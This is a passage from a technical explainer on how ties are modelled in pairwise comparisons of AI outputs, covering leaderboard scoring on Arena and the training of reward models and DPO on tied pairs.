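Regression also lets the analyst include possible reasons for a preference, called covariates. The modelled difference between A and B can then vary with features of the outputs, the rater or the comparison.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews such models and illustrates them with data from 303 Viennese students who compared six universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A Thurstonian model fitted to all the pairs estimated the chances at 61 percent for London, 28 percent for Paris and 11 percent for no preference. Adding covariates made the estimates depend on the student. For a management student who spoke both English and French well, London's chance fell to 46 percent and Paris's rose to 41 percent, mainly because students tended to choose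 universities where they knew the language.

The equivalent for AI outputs might be length or the presence of citations. If A cites sources more often than B, the analyst can add a term for the difference in citations. The remaining d then estimates A's lead when both outputs cite equally often, provided the data include enough such pairs. The developer has to decide whether to use this estimate or the lead with citations included. Users who value citations will experience the latter, but an AI judge's automatic preference for citations should be removed.

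A trait of the rater, such as age, can't enter in this way by itself, because it would add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. It can matter by interacting with a feature of the outputs, as a student's French did with Paris, or by changing the threshold, if older raters declare more ties. Christensen and colleagues test both possibilities on invented data in their companion document. Among 100 women, 20 preferred the first product, 20 had no preference and 60 preferred the second. The figures for 100 men were 10, 20 and 70. The estimated d′ was 0.79 for women and 1.24 for men, but the interval for the gap ran from −0.03 to 0.94, so even 100 judgments per group were too few to settle whether a gap that large was real. A separate test found no evidence that the two groups had different thresholds (p = 0.38).

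Position is a feature of the comparison, and the usual way to model it is to add a bonus to the score of whichever output the rater sees first. Arnaudo and colleagues point out that, in Davidson's model, this makes ties most likely when the first output is worse by just enough to cancel the bonus. They prefer a model in which position affects which output wins but not whether there is a tie. That model is harder to estimate, because a program may settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. If the developer randomizes the order of outputs, the choice between the models should make little difference to the scores.

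### Checking the fit

The running example can't show which statistical model is right. Each of the three reproduces 84, 60 and 56 exactly, because two parameters can always match two independent shares. A test requires more items or repeated conditions, so that there are more independent shares than parameters. Comparing three AI models in all three pairings gives six independent shares and three parameters, which leaves three degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

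The standard test compares the observed counts with the fitted ones. For the typewriter ribbons, Agresti's measure of misfit was 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model, 49.8 for the cumulative logistic model and 54.8 for the cumulative normal model. A correct model would give about 53 on average, so all three fit acceptably. They also ranked the five ribbons in the same order. Thirty secretaries were too few to tell the models apart, and most AI datasets will also have too few comparisons of any single pair to do so.

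Lopsided pairs are the best place to look for a difference between the three models. If one output wins nine times as often as the other, and each model uses the tie parameter from the running example, Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 16 percent of comparisons, the Thurstonian model 19 percent and Davidson 21 percent. Distinguishing Davidson from Rao–Kupper takes roughly 500 comparisons of such a pair. All three models assume that ties become more common as two competitors get closer, which is easier to check. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* supports this assumption, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its margin.

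Bradley–Terry and Davidson models also assume that a single score per competitor is enough and that judgments are independent. Either assumption can fail however the analyst handles ties. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of scores fits, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting either model to data with many such cycles can distort the ranking. Independence can fail when one person makes several judgments. In a tasting where 53 students each compared three colas, Agresti's test for any difference between the drinks gave a p-value of 0.02 when he treated each student's answers as independent and 0.18 when he allowed for dependence between them.

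### When the choice changes the ranking

With only two competitors, every method in the table above puts the one with more wins first. With three or more, the treatment of ties can change the order, and dropping them is the most likely to do so. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons for each pair of three AI models:

| Pair | First model wins | Ties | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 30 | 60 | 10 |
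| B against C | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| A against B | 40 | 20 | 40 |

If the developer drops the ties, A comes first, because A beat C three times as often as it lost to C, while B beat C only 2.2 times as often as it lost. Halving and all three tie models put B first. With each tie counted as half a point, B took 65 points from C and A took only 60. The ties between A and C now affect the ranking even in Davidson's model, because the pairs share one tie parameter and an unusually high tie rate suggests that A and C are close.

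The reversal also suggests that the model may fit the data poorly. With a single tie parameter, Davidson's model predicts ties in about a third of comparisons for every pair, but the actual rates are 60, 20 and 20 percent. Perhaps A and C come from the same developer and often write nearly the same answer. Butler and Whelan describe an extension that gives each competitor its own tendency to tie. Chess analysts have used it for players who draw unusually often. It would fit this table better, though a tendency specific to one pair needs a parameter for that pair.

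Firth and colleagues explain that if every pair has the same number of comparisons, Davidson's model always ranks competitors by points, with a tie worth half a win. Halving gives the same order, but Rao–Kupper may not. Suppose A and B are even with each other as in the table, and that against C, A has 41 wins, 40 ties and 19 losses, while B has 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses. A leads by 111 points to 110, but Rao–Kupper puts B first. The difference between their Rao–Kupper scores is only about 0.02, which is far too small to establish with 100 comparisons per pair. A developer who sees two models swap places like this should call them level.

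Rankings are less predictable when some pairs are compared far more often than others, because a competitor's total points then depend on how often it faced each opponent. In the study of Viennese students, all pairs of universities were compared about equally often and ties were fairly rare. Counting each tie as half a win for both universities gave the same order and nearly the same scores as modelling ties directly, but Cattelan cautions that the results can differ when many people have no preference. With 30 percent ties, as in the running example, a developer should fit both a threshold model and Davidson's, and look closely at any two competitors whose order differs between them.

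## Ranking AI models when ties depend on the prompt

Visitors to a public leaderboard write their own prompts, so each pair of models answers a slightly different set. Some prompts produce more ties than others, so a pair's tie rate depends partly on what people asked, as does the gap between the two models' scores. In the tie models described so far, the chance of a tie depends only on the two competitors and a tie parameter, not on the prompt.

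### From votes to scores

LMArena, which now operates as Arena, runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into scores, according to its *FAQ*. The scores are on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard's open-source code, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points and Grok 4 has 1,093, a 31-point lead that gives Gemini an expected win rate of about 54 percent.

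Leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* still used this rule for its Bradley–Terry rankings in 2026. In the running example, A leads by 49 points under this rule and by 70 points if ties are dropped.

The effect of a single tie is easiest to see in a system that updates scores after every vote, such as Elo. After each comparison, a model's score changes by

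K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose A leads B by 100 points, so that its expected result is 0.64, and K is 10. A win earns A 3.6 points, a loss costs it 6.4 and a tie costs it 1.4. B's score moves by the same amount in the other direction. A tie therefore always narrows the gap, unless the scores are already equal.

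A batch fit finds the scores that best match all the votes at once, so it has no such steps, but ties have a similar effect. Another 100 ties in the running example would cut A's lead from 49 points to 33.

### Ties and "both bad" votes on Arena

Arena's FAQ doesn't explain how ties and "both bad" votes enter the scores. The published code contains the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for features such as response style, but no separate tie model, and its simplest example fits Bradley–Terry to a public dataset without first removing the ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, describe an earlier version of the site's method, which counted a tie as both a win and a loss for each model. Arena probably still counts an ordinary tie as half a win for each model, and quite possibly treats "both bad" votes the same way.

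Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research database of 128,287 comparisons, codes the same votes differently. It gives a tie 0.5 but "both bad" 0, the same as a loss. If 20 of the 60 ties in the running example were "both bad" votes, giving both models 0 for them would lower A's average result from 57 to 52 percent and B's from 43 to 38. The gap would stay at 14 points, but the averages would now partly reflect whether the answers were any good.

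Arena has also started to count votes that can't be ties. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turns 10 percent of chats with one model into comparisons between two. These votes have counted towards the leaderboard since May. Arena discards the comparison if the visitor skips the vote, so every vote is decisive. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than those in Arena's usual comparisons.

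Both differences probably make the gaps between models look larger. If everyone who pressed "tie" in the running example had skipped instead, A would lead by 70 points rather than 49. Arena added terms to its fit to correct for two biases in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Neither term corrects for the missing ties. The missing ties have little effect on the order as long as all models get a similar share of their votes from each source. A strong model that got an unusually large share of its votes from the new source would score somewhat too high.

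### How easy prompts shrink a gap

The running example can show what the mix of prompts does to a score. Suppose the developer's 200 comparisons used 100 hard prompts, such as finding a bug in a long program, and 100 easy ones, such as converting miles to kilometres. Model A is clearly better on the hard prompts:

| Prompts | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 60 | 10 | 30 |
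| 100 easy | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| Total | 84 | 60 | 56 |

On the easy prompts, raters tie half the time and otherwise split almost evenly. Now suppose the developer collects another 200 comparisons on easy prompts, with the same proportions. Neither model has changed, but A's lead shrinks however the analyst handles the ties. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson estimates are converted here to leaderboard points:

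| Prompts | Ties halved | Rao–Kupper | Ties dropped, or Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 108 | 109 | 120 |
| 100 hard, 100 easy | 49 | 54 | 70 |
| 100 hard, 300 easy | 21 | 25 | 35 |

Dropping ties only partly removes the effect of the easy prompts. Half of the easy comparisons here end in decisive votes that are nearly random, and those votes also dilute A's lead. If the easy prompts produced only ties, dropping ties would remove their effect completely.

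The extra votes weaken the evidence that A is ahead. On the hard prompts alone, A leads by 30 votes, which is 3.2 times the lead that chance would typically produce among 90 decisive votes. After 400 comparisons, A leads by 24 votes, only 1.5 times the typical chance lead. A developer who collects more votes on easy prompts to settle a close contest may end up less sure which model is better.

Each figure in the table is correct for its own mix of prompts. If three quarters of a product's users ask easy questions, the bottom row describes how often its users would be better off with A. The 108 or 120 points would matter more to a company that wants a model for debugging. The figures become misleading when someone compares a gap from one mix of prompts with a gap from another, for instance on the same leaderboard a year apart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes it as an advantage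 of Chatbot Arena that people can ask new questions every day, which lets the test evolve with the models. But as the questions change, the meaning of a 50-point lead can change too.

Arena publishes rankings for harder prompts. Its "Hard" category covers about a third of all prompts, and its "Expert" category, added in November 2025, covers only 5.5 percent. Arena reports that the Expert category separates models more sharply, as expected if easier prompts reduce the measured differences between models.

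Smaller gaps between scores also affect which models Arena presents as tied. Arena gives each model a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank it could hold given the margins of error of all the scores, and calls two models tied if their spreads overlap. These ties in rank are different from tied votes, but a large number of easy prompts can produce more ties in rank by pulling the scores closer together.

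### Does a tie mean that two models are equal?

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are about equally good. Tang and colleagues suspected that ties mostly reflect the prompt instead, and tested this by ignoring the ties in three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 of 17 models that interpret images. About 30 to 40 percent of the votes in each set were ties.

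The researchers went through the votes in order. Before each vote, they used the two models' current scores to predict a win, a loss or a tie, and after it they updated the scores. They did this with four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2 (a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each score is), a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every vote, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to match players on Xbox Live. They then repeated the test without updating the scores after ties, but still counted ties when measuring accuracy.

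Skipping these updates improved the predictions. The average relative gain was 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for Bradley–Terry, 0.7 percent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from simply using fewer votes.

The gains are small. With Bradley–Terry, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 percent on the search data and from 47.0 to 47.5 percent on the image data. Always guessing the most common outcome would be right between a third and 40 percent of the time, so the scores don't predict individual votes very well with or without ties.

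A rating system needs a cutoff below which it predicts a tie. The researchers tuned this cutoff on the first 5 percent of the votes with tie updates included, which should have favoured the usual method, if anything. They also tried a range of other cutoffs, and ignoring ties did better with all of them.

To find out what ties reflect, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0, which tend to have one right answer. If the tie rate is normally 35 percent, a ratio of 1.37 raises it to 48 percent. How close the two models' scores were made hardly any difference. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest score gaps, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

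### What the result counts against

The experiment is good evidence against pulling two scores together after every tie. It is weaker evidence that ties contain no useful information, because all four systems use a tie in much the same way, as a sign that the models are close, and none can use it as evidence that the prompt was easy. With only two competitors, Davidson's model already avoids the main problem, because ties don't change its estimate of the gap between them.

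The results fit this reading, though four rating systems are too few to establish it. Elo, the simplest, gained most from ignoring ties. TrueSkill, the only one with a built-in tie threshold, gained least, and on the image data it became slightly worse at predicting which model would win a decisive vote.

The finding about closeness is also weaker evidence against the threshold models than it seems, because those models predict that tie rates change little over the rating gaps common on leaderboards. With the Rao–Kupper threshold from the running example, the predicted tie rate is 30.7 percent for equally good models, 28.5 percent at a gap of 100 points, and 23.0 percent at 200 points. The rate at 100 points is 0.93 times the rate for equally good models, which is within the range that Tang and colleagues found for the most distant pairs. In LMArena's published example, only 63 points separate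 the first model from the tenth. The finding would count against a threshold model only if many pairs in the data were several hundred points apart.

This may also explain part of the conflict with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found that close pairs tied more often. That analysis compared whole pairs with hundreds of votes each, which averaged out most of the noise in single votes. It also measured closeness by each pair's own margin rather than by a gap between overall scores. Its median tie rate was still almost twice as high for close pairs as for all pairs, a larger difference than one would expect from Tang and colleagues' ratios. Nobody seems to have tried to reconcile the two results.

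Prompt difficulty can't explain most ties either. If the easiest group makes up a tenth of the prompts, a ratio of 1.37 means it supplies about 13 percent of the ties. If it makes up a fifth, it supplies about 26 percent. There is no clear increase in ties on the hardest prompts, although one would expect more ties where both models fail. The difficulty ratings come from a single AI model and may differ from those a visitor would give. Many easy prompts are also objective (the capital of Peru, say), so the ratios for easy and objective prompts partly measure the same thing.

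The largest open question is whether the result holds for a batch fit, which is how Arena computes its leaderboard. Scores that update after every vote depend on the order of the votes and can give recent votes more weight. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these scores don't converge to the true values, while batch scores do if true values exist. In a batch fit, counting a tie as half a win for each model mainly shrinks all the gaps between scores. The predicted winner of each pair then usually stays the same, so ignoring ties has less room to improve predictions. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with batch scores.

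Some evidence suggests that the order of models would often stay the same. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, ranked the systems with Davidson's model, with Rao–Kupper and with halved ties. It also varied whether verdicts that changed with the order of presentation counted as ties. All 12 combinations of settings gave the same ranking. This is less reassuring for public leaderboards, where the numbers of comparisons are uneven. The systems in *ORAV*'s main comparison all responded to the same 350 tasks, and Davidson's model and halving are bound to agree on the order when the numbers of comparisons are nearly equal.

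The top places on Chatbot Arena are also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change the top model. Those votes were chosen for their effect on the ranking, and a rule for handling ties doesn't select votes that way. But the rule affects a fifth or more of all votes, so it could easily decide which of two nearly level models comes first.

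### Tie parameters for pairs and prompts

A statistical model can have several tie parameters if a single one for all comparisons is too crude. In December 2024, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested 30 model configurations on 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 129 AI models. Ties made up 20.4 percent of the comparisons. Standard tie models such as Rao–Kupper, which use the same threshold for every pair of AI models, had prediction errors of 10 to 20 percent. Letting the threshold vary from pair to pair improved the fit substantially.

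A separate threshold for each pair would be hard to estimate because the 129 models form 8,256 pairs, with an average of about 167 comparisons and 34 ties each. The statisticians therefore built the thresholds from a much smaller set of numbers. In the simplest case, each AI model has its own tendency to tie, and a pair's threshold is the sum of the two tendencies, which takes 129 numbers. Adding more sets of numbers allows for pairs that tie unusually often given how often each model ties with others.

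A tie threshold for each pair of models can describe which pairs tie, but it doesn't change with the prompt. A high threshold may mean that the two models write alike, or that visitors happened to ask them easy questions.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, LMArena researchers Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 1.5 million votes to take a prompt and score each of 130 AI models on it. One version also produces a tie coefficient for the prompt and uses it as the threshold in a Rao–Kupper model. Two AI models can then have a high chance of tying on a request to convert miles to kilometres without this counting as evidence about how they compare at debugging.

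Another version handles "both bad" votes by adding an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of 1. If A and B have strengths a and b on the prompt, then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b)

Suppose the tie parameter is 2. If the two models' scores, a and b, are both 1, the chance of a "both bad" vote is 33 percent and the chance of an ordinary tie is 17 percent. If both scores are 9, the chances are 5 and 30 percent. The models are equally matched in each case, so plain Bradley–Terry would treat the cases as identical. Here the scores also reflect absolute quality, because weak models get more "both bad" votes.

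Which model wins clearly depends on the prompt. On 41,507 votes held back from training, the best prompt-specific model improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on random guessing. In January 2025, a system that used prompt-specific scores to send each prompt to a suitable model took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. These results are less direct evidence about ties, because they don't separate the benefit of the tie coefficient from that of prompt-specific scores.

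The worked example shows why the scores have to vary as well. Suppose the developer fits Davidson's model to the 200 comparisons with separate tie parameters for hard and easy prompts, but a single score difference between A and B. The model fits the tie rates perfectly but still estimates a lead of 70 points. The score difference must also vary for the fit to show that A leads by 120 points on hard prompts and trails by a statistically meaningless 14 on easy ones. The two-step model of Arnaudo and colleagues, which first predicts whether a comparison is decisive and then who wins, would be a convenient base, since an analyst could add prompt difficulty to either step.

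A developer with a few hundred votes can't train a language model to estimate difficulty, and even a large site would struggle to run a separate leaderboard for each kind of prompt. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL database queries needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts. SQL prompts make up only 0.6 percent of what visitors ask, so the site would need around a million votes in total.

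Two or three broad groups are more realistic. The developer can sort the prompts by difficulty before anyone votes, have a person check a sample if an AI model does the sorting, and report the counts for each group separately. For an overall figure, the developer can weight each group by its share of real users' prompts. If easy prompts make up half of the test set but 80 percent of the traffic, the easy results should count for 80 percent of the total. The hard group will usually need most of the additional votes.

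## Training reward models and language models on ties

A leaderboard reduces thousands of votes to one score per model, but a reward model scores individual texts, so each tied pair matters separately in training. The developer in the running example has 140 pairs with a winner and 60 without, and must decide what a reward model should learn from those 60.

Small errors in a reward model's scores can have large effects. When a developer trains a language model to earn high scores, a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Liu and colleagues give the ideal result, in which training multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies that answer's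 probability relative to the other's by about 148.

*TODO* gives an example of such a pair from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI models. The prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was involved in professionally. Both answers say ballet, with nearly the same details, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. A widely used version of the dataset still lists one as chosen and the other as rejected.

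### Losses for a tied pair

Let d be the reward margin, the first output's score minus the second's. If the first output won, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. This loss doesn't cover ties, because it requires a winner.

Some large labs discard tied pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 avoided near-ties by sampling several responses and training on the ones that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. A developer can also keep a tied pair and name a winner anyway, which trains the model to prefer one of two equally good outputs.

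A soft label counts the tie as half a vote for each output, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots and OpenAI did for WebGPT:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. It matches the average effect of choosing the winner by coin toss, without the noise of the tosses. Other weights can represent graded answers such as "slightly better", but the developer has to decide what percentage each answer stands for. If the first output gets 75 percent of a vote and the second gets 25 percent, the loss is lowest when d is about 1.1.

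The developer can also give ties their own probability and use −log P(tie) as the loss. In the Rao–Kupper model, with a threshold α and θ = e^α, that probability is

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α)

The table shows how strongly each treatment moves the scores at three margins. A positive number means the treatment brings the scores together, and a negative number means it pushes them apart. Both tie models assume that equally good outputs tie half the time (θ = 3).

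| Treatment of the tied pair | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name the first output the winner | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Soft label of 50 percent | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Rao–Kupper tie | 0 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Davidson tie | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The Rao–Kupper model also changes the loss for decisive votes to −log σ(d − α). When the scores are equal, the gradient of this loss with respect to d has magnitude 0.75 rather than 0.50, because under the model a rater picks a winner only when the perceived difference is larger than the threshold.

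The Davidson loss in the table is closely related to the soft-label loss, just as Davidson's model is closely related to counting each tie as half a win for each side in a ranking. Summed over wins and ties, this Davidson loss equals exactly twice the soft-label loss at half the margin, apart from a constant. In DPO, the margin is proportional to β, so a developer can reproduce this version of the Davidson loss by using soft labels and halving β.

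Another option is to require a smaller margin m for weaker preferences, using the loss −log σ(d − m), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's. A strong preference might get an m of 1 and a slight one an m of 0. This suits slight preferences better than ties, because one response must still be labeled the winner. Even with m at 0, the loss pushes equal scores apart, with a gradient of magnitude 0.50 with respect to d.

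### How guessing shrinks the margins

Liu and colleagues worked out what happens when raters have no tie option. They assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. The chance that a rater picks A is then P(A wins) + ½ P(tie). A Bradley–Terry fit looks for the margin d̂ that reproduces this chance, so

e^d̂ = (P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)) / (P(B wins) + ½ P(tie))

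Substituting the Rao–Kupper probabilities and taking logarithms gives

d̂ = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d)]

If A is better, e^−d and the fraction are both less than 1, so the fraction's logarithm is negative and the fitted margin is smaller than the true one. As d grows, e^−d approaches 0 and the fraction approaches 2θ / (1 + θ²), so the margin shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ).

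In the running example, d is 0.31 and α is 0.63, which makes θ about 1.88. The correction is −0.03, and the fitted margin is 0.28, the same as from counting ties as half-wins. With this threshold, even a very large margin would shrink by only 0.19.

Under the formula, small margins shrink by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate between equally good outputs. In the running example, that rate is about 31 percent, so small margins shrink by about 9 percent. If equally good outputs tied two thirds of the time, the shrinkage would be 44 percent.

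Discarding the ties has the opposite effect. Under the same Rao–Kupper model, it exaggerates a small margin by a fraction equal to the tie rate, or about 31 percent here, which is about three times the distortion from guessing. Under Davidson's model, discarding ties causes no distortion.

The derivation depends heavily on how undecided raters guess. If they follow whatever slight difference they perceive, A gets 57.7 percent of the forced votes rather than 57.0 percent, and the Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true margin exactly. In 200 judgments, the two percentages differ by between one and two votes.

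The result is also only approximate for more than two outputs. Suppose θ is 3, A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point. The formula shrinks each of these margins to 0.77 and A's 2-point margin over C to 1.61. No set of scores can produce all three margins, because the first two imply that A leads C by 1.54. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with the most weight on the pairs that raters compare most often.

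The shrinkage never changes which of two outputs has the higher score, so it does no harm if the developer only wants to pick the better one. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the margin, but a slightly lower β cancels the effect if all margins shrink by about the same percentage. In the running example, small margins shrink by 9 percent and a margin of 3 shrinks by 6 percent, which is close to uniform. The case for modelling ties is stronger when ties are much more common than in this example.

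### Experiments with ties from AI judges

Liu and colleagues first tested their result in a simulation with a known reward function. Training a reward model with the tie probabilities instead of random winners reduced its average error in estimating margins by only 0.02 to 0.04 points.

They then used an Anthropic dataset that has no ties, and added an offset to the DPO loss to correct for the shrinkage. With Pythia-160M, a very small language model, accuracy at predicting the preferred response rose from 53.3 percent to 60.4 percent at the best of three settings. All the accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test set had only 240 pairs. If so, the 7-point gain could well be due to chance.

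With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected model beat ordinary DPO in 55.8 percent of comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7 percent when Qwen2 was. The training data contained no ties, so these results don't show a benefit from training on them. The win rates also leave out comparisons that the judges called ties.

The best setting in the small-model test was a θ of 5, which Liu and colleagues kept for their later experiments. This setting implies that equally good responses tie 67 percent of the time, and that 19 percent of pairs still tie at a margin of 3. Of the more than 160,000 pairs in the dataset, the same two judges, Llama 3 and Qwen2, judged only 847 (about 0.5 percent) and 3,553 (about 2 percent) equally good, respectively. The offset may therefore have helped for a reason other than correcting a real shrinkage.

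In the final experiment, the researchers did train on these AI-labelled ties. For each of several mixtures of tied and untied pairs, they compared DPO with a version that used the Rao–Kupper probabilities. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and did best when every training pair was a tie.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. In DPO, every margin starts at zero, because an output's score measures how much its probability has changed since training began. A tie contributes no gradient at a margin of zero, so a model trained only on ties with this loss should not change. Its high win rate suggests that ordinary DPO made the other model worse by training it on arbitrary winners, rather than that the model learned anything useful from ties.

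*TODO* used larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, and trained them on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent were ties. A pair counted as a tie if an AI had given both responses the same score. The paper's Rao–Kupper version of DPO predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO, both on similar data and on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. But it also did better when the training data had no ties. On such data, its loss is ordinary DPO with a fixed margin of α, so part of the advantage probably comes from the margin rather than the ties.

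### Translation and summarization with ties

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative experiments, because they compared training on ties with discarding them. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarization, they trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they treated the pair with the smallest margin according to an earlier DPO model as a tie. These ties made up about 15 percent of the pairs.

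No person labelled the ties. Each tied pair had a nominal winner, which ordinary DPO used and the two tie losses ignored. To check that the choice of winner mattered little, the researchers swapped winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries. The model trained on the swapped pairs beat human-written summaries 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent without the swap, a small difference for a test on 256 summaries.

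The table gives each method's best result, followed by the model's KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. Where several settings shared the best result, the table gives the one closest to the starting model. It leaves out one Chinese–English model that raised its BLEURT score by writing translations three times too long.

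| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, ties discarded | 67.1 at 29.0 | 76.5 at 10.7 | 71.5% at 57.1 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 66.6 at 18.2 | 76.4 at 8.5 | 69.5% at 70.7 |
| Rao–Kupper loss with ties | 67.1 at 11.7 | 76.6 at 13.3 | 68.0% at 12.5 |
| Davidson loss with ties | 67.1 at 13.3 | 76.6 at 10.3 | 71.5% at 54.1 |

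Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best result on all three tasks. The tie losses mostly avoided this drop but didn't clearly beat DPO with the ties discarded. The main benefit Chen and colleagues claim is that the tie losses reached similar quality while staying closer to the starting model.

The strongest evidence for this comes from the summaries. At a divergence of about 6, the Rao–Kupper model won 65.6 percent of comparisons, compared with 59.0 percent for the model trained without ties. At a divergence of 10 to 12, they won 68.0 and 63.7 percent. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points and comes from a single training run, so neither gap is conclusive by itself.

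The Chinese–English result is less convincing because every run without ties ended at a distance of at least 29 from the starting model. A higher β would have kept these runs closer, and their BLEURT scores were not yet falling at the highest β values tried. On French–English, where some runs without ties stayed close to the starting model, all the methods scored about the same.

The French–English results also show that staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee good output. One Rao–Kupper model ended at a divergence of 11.6 from the starting model and wrote translations 50 percent longer than the reference translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference wording, was 26.1. A model trained without ties ended at almost the same divergence, 11.8, but its translations were the right length and its BLEU score was 38.8. BLEURT, the automatic score used to define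 the ties, was nearly equal for the two models and so didn't reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues didn't test soft labels separately, but if Davidson's loss is equivalent to soft labels with half the β, its rows in the table also show how soft labels would have performed. Their Davidson models did about as well as their Rao–Kupper models, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from no longer naming a winner, and much less from the exact tie model.

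### Telling ties from clear preferences

A tie model can also predict whether a new pair is a tie. Given the margin, it labels the pair with the most probable outcome: a win for the first output, a win for the second, or a tie. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 ties from a separate set of Chinese–English translations. With β at 0.1, the accuracies were:

| Training | Prediction rule | Clear pairs | Ties | Overall |
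|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties discarded | Rao–Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, ties given a winner | Rao–Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper loss with ties | Rao–Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, ties discarded | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, ties given a winner | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| Davidson loss with ties | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

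The tie losses raised overall accuracy from between 60 and 65 percent to about 73 percent. Training on the ties with ordinary DPO was enough to produce more than half of that gain. However, the models trained without ties were better at recognising clear preferences.

Models trained without ties were overconfident about tied pairs. Their margins on ties averaged 0.7, close to zero, but had a standard deviation of 13.2. The models therefore strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, the first about as often as the second. With the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

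This is the strongest evidence in the study that models can learn something from ties that they don't learn from clear pairs. But the test was easier than real use, because it only paired the best of 32 translations with the worst, and the two with the closest scores with each other. Real raters often have a slight preference, and those pairs may be much harder for a model to tell from ties.

### Why ties keep a model close to its starting point

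A tie in DPO works as regularization, meaning that it limits how much training changes the model. Suppose raters would pick the first of two outputs with probability γ. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities by

(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β)

For a tie, γ is one half, so the fraction is 1 and the ratio stays the same. A decisive pair can change the model a lot, but a tied pair has no influence until other pairs have changed the ratio, when it pulls the ratio back toward its original value. About half of the pairs in the translation data were ties, which may explain why the effect was stronger there than in the summaries.

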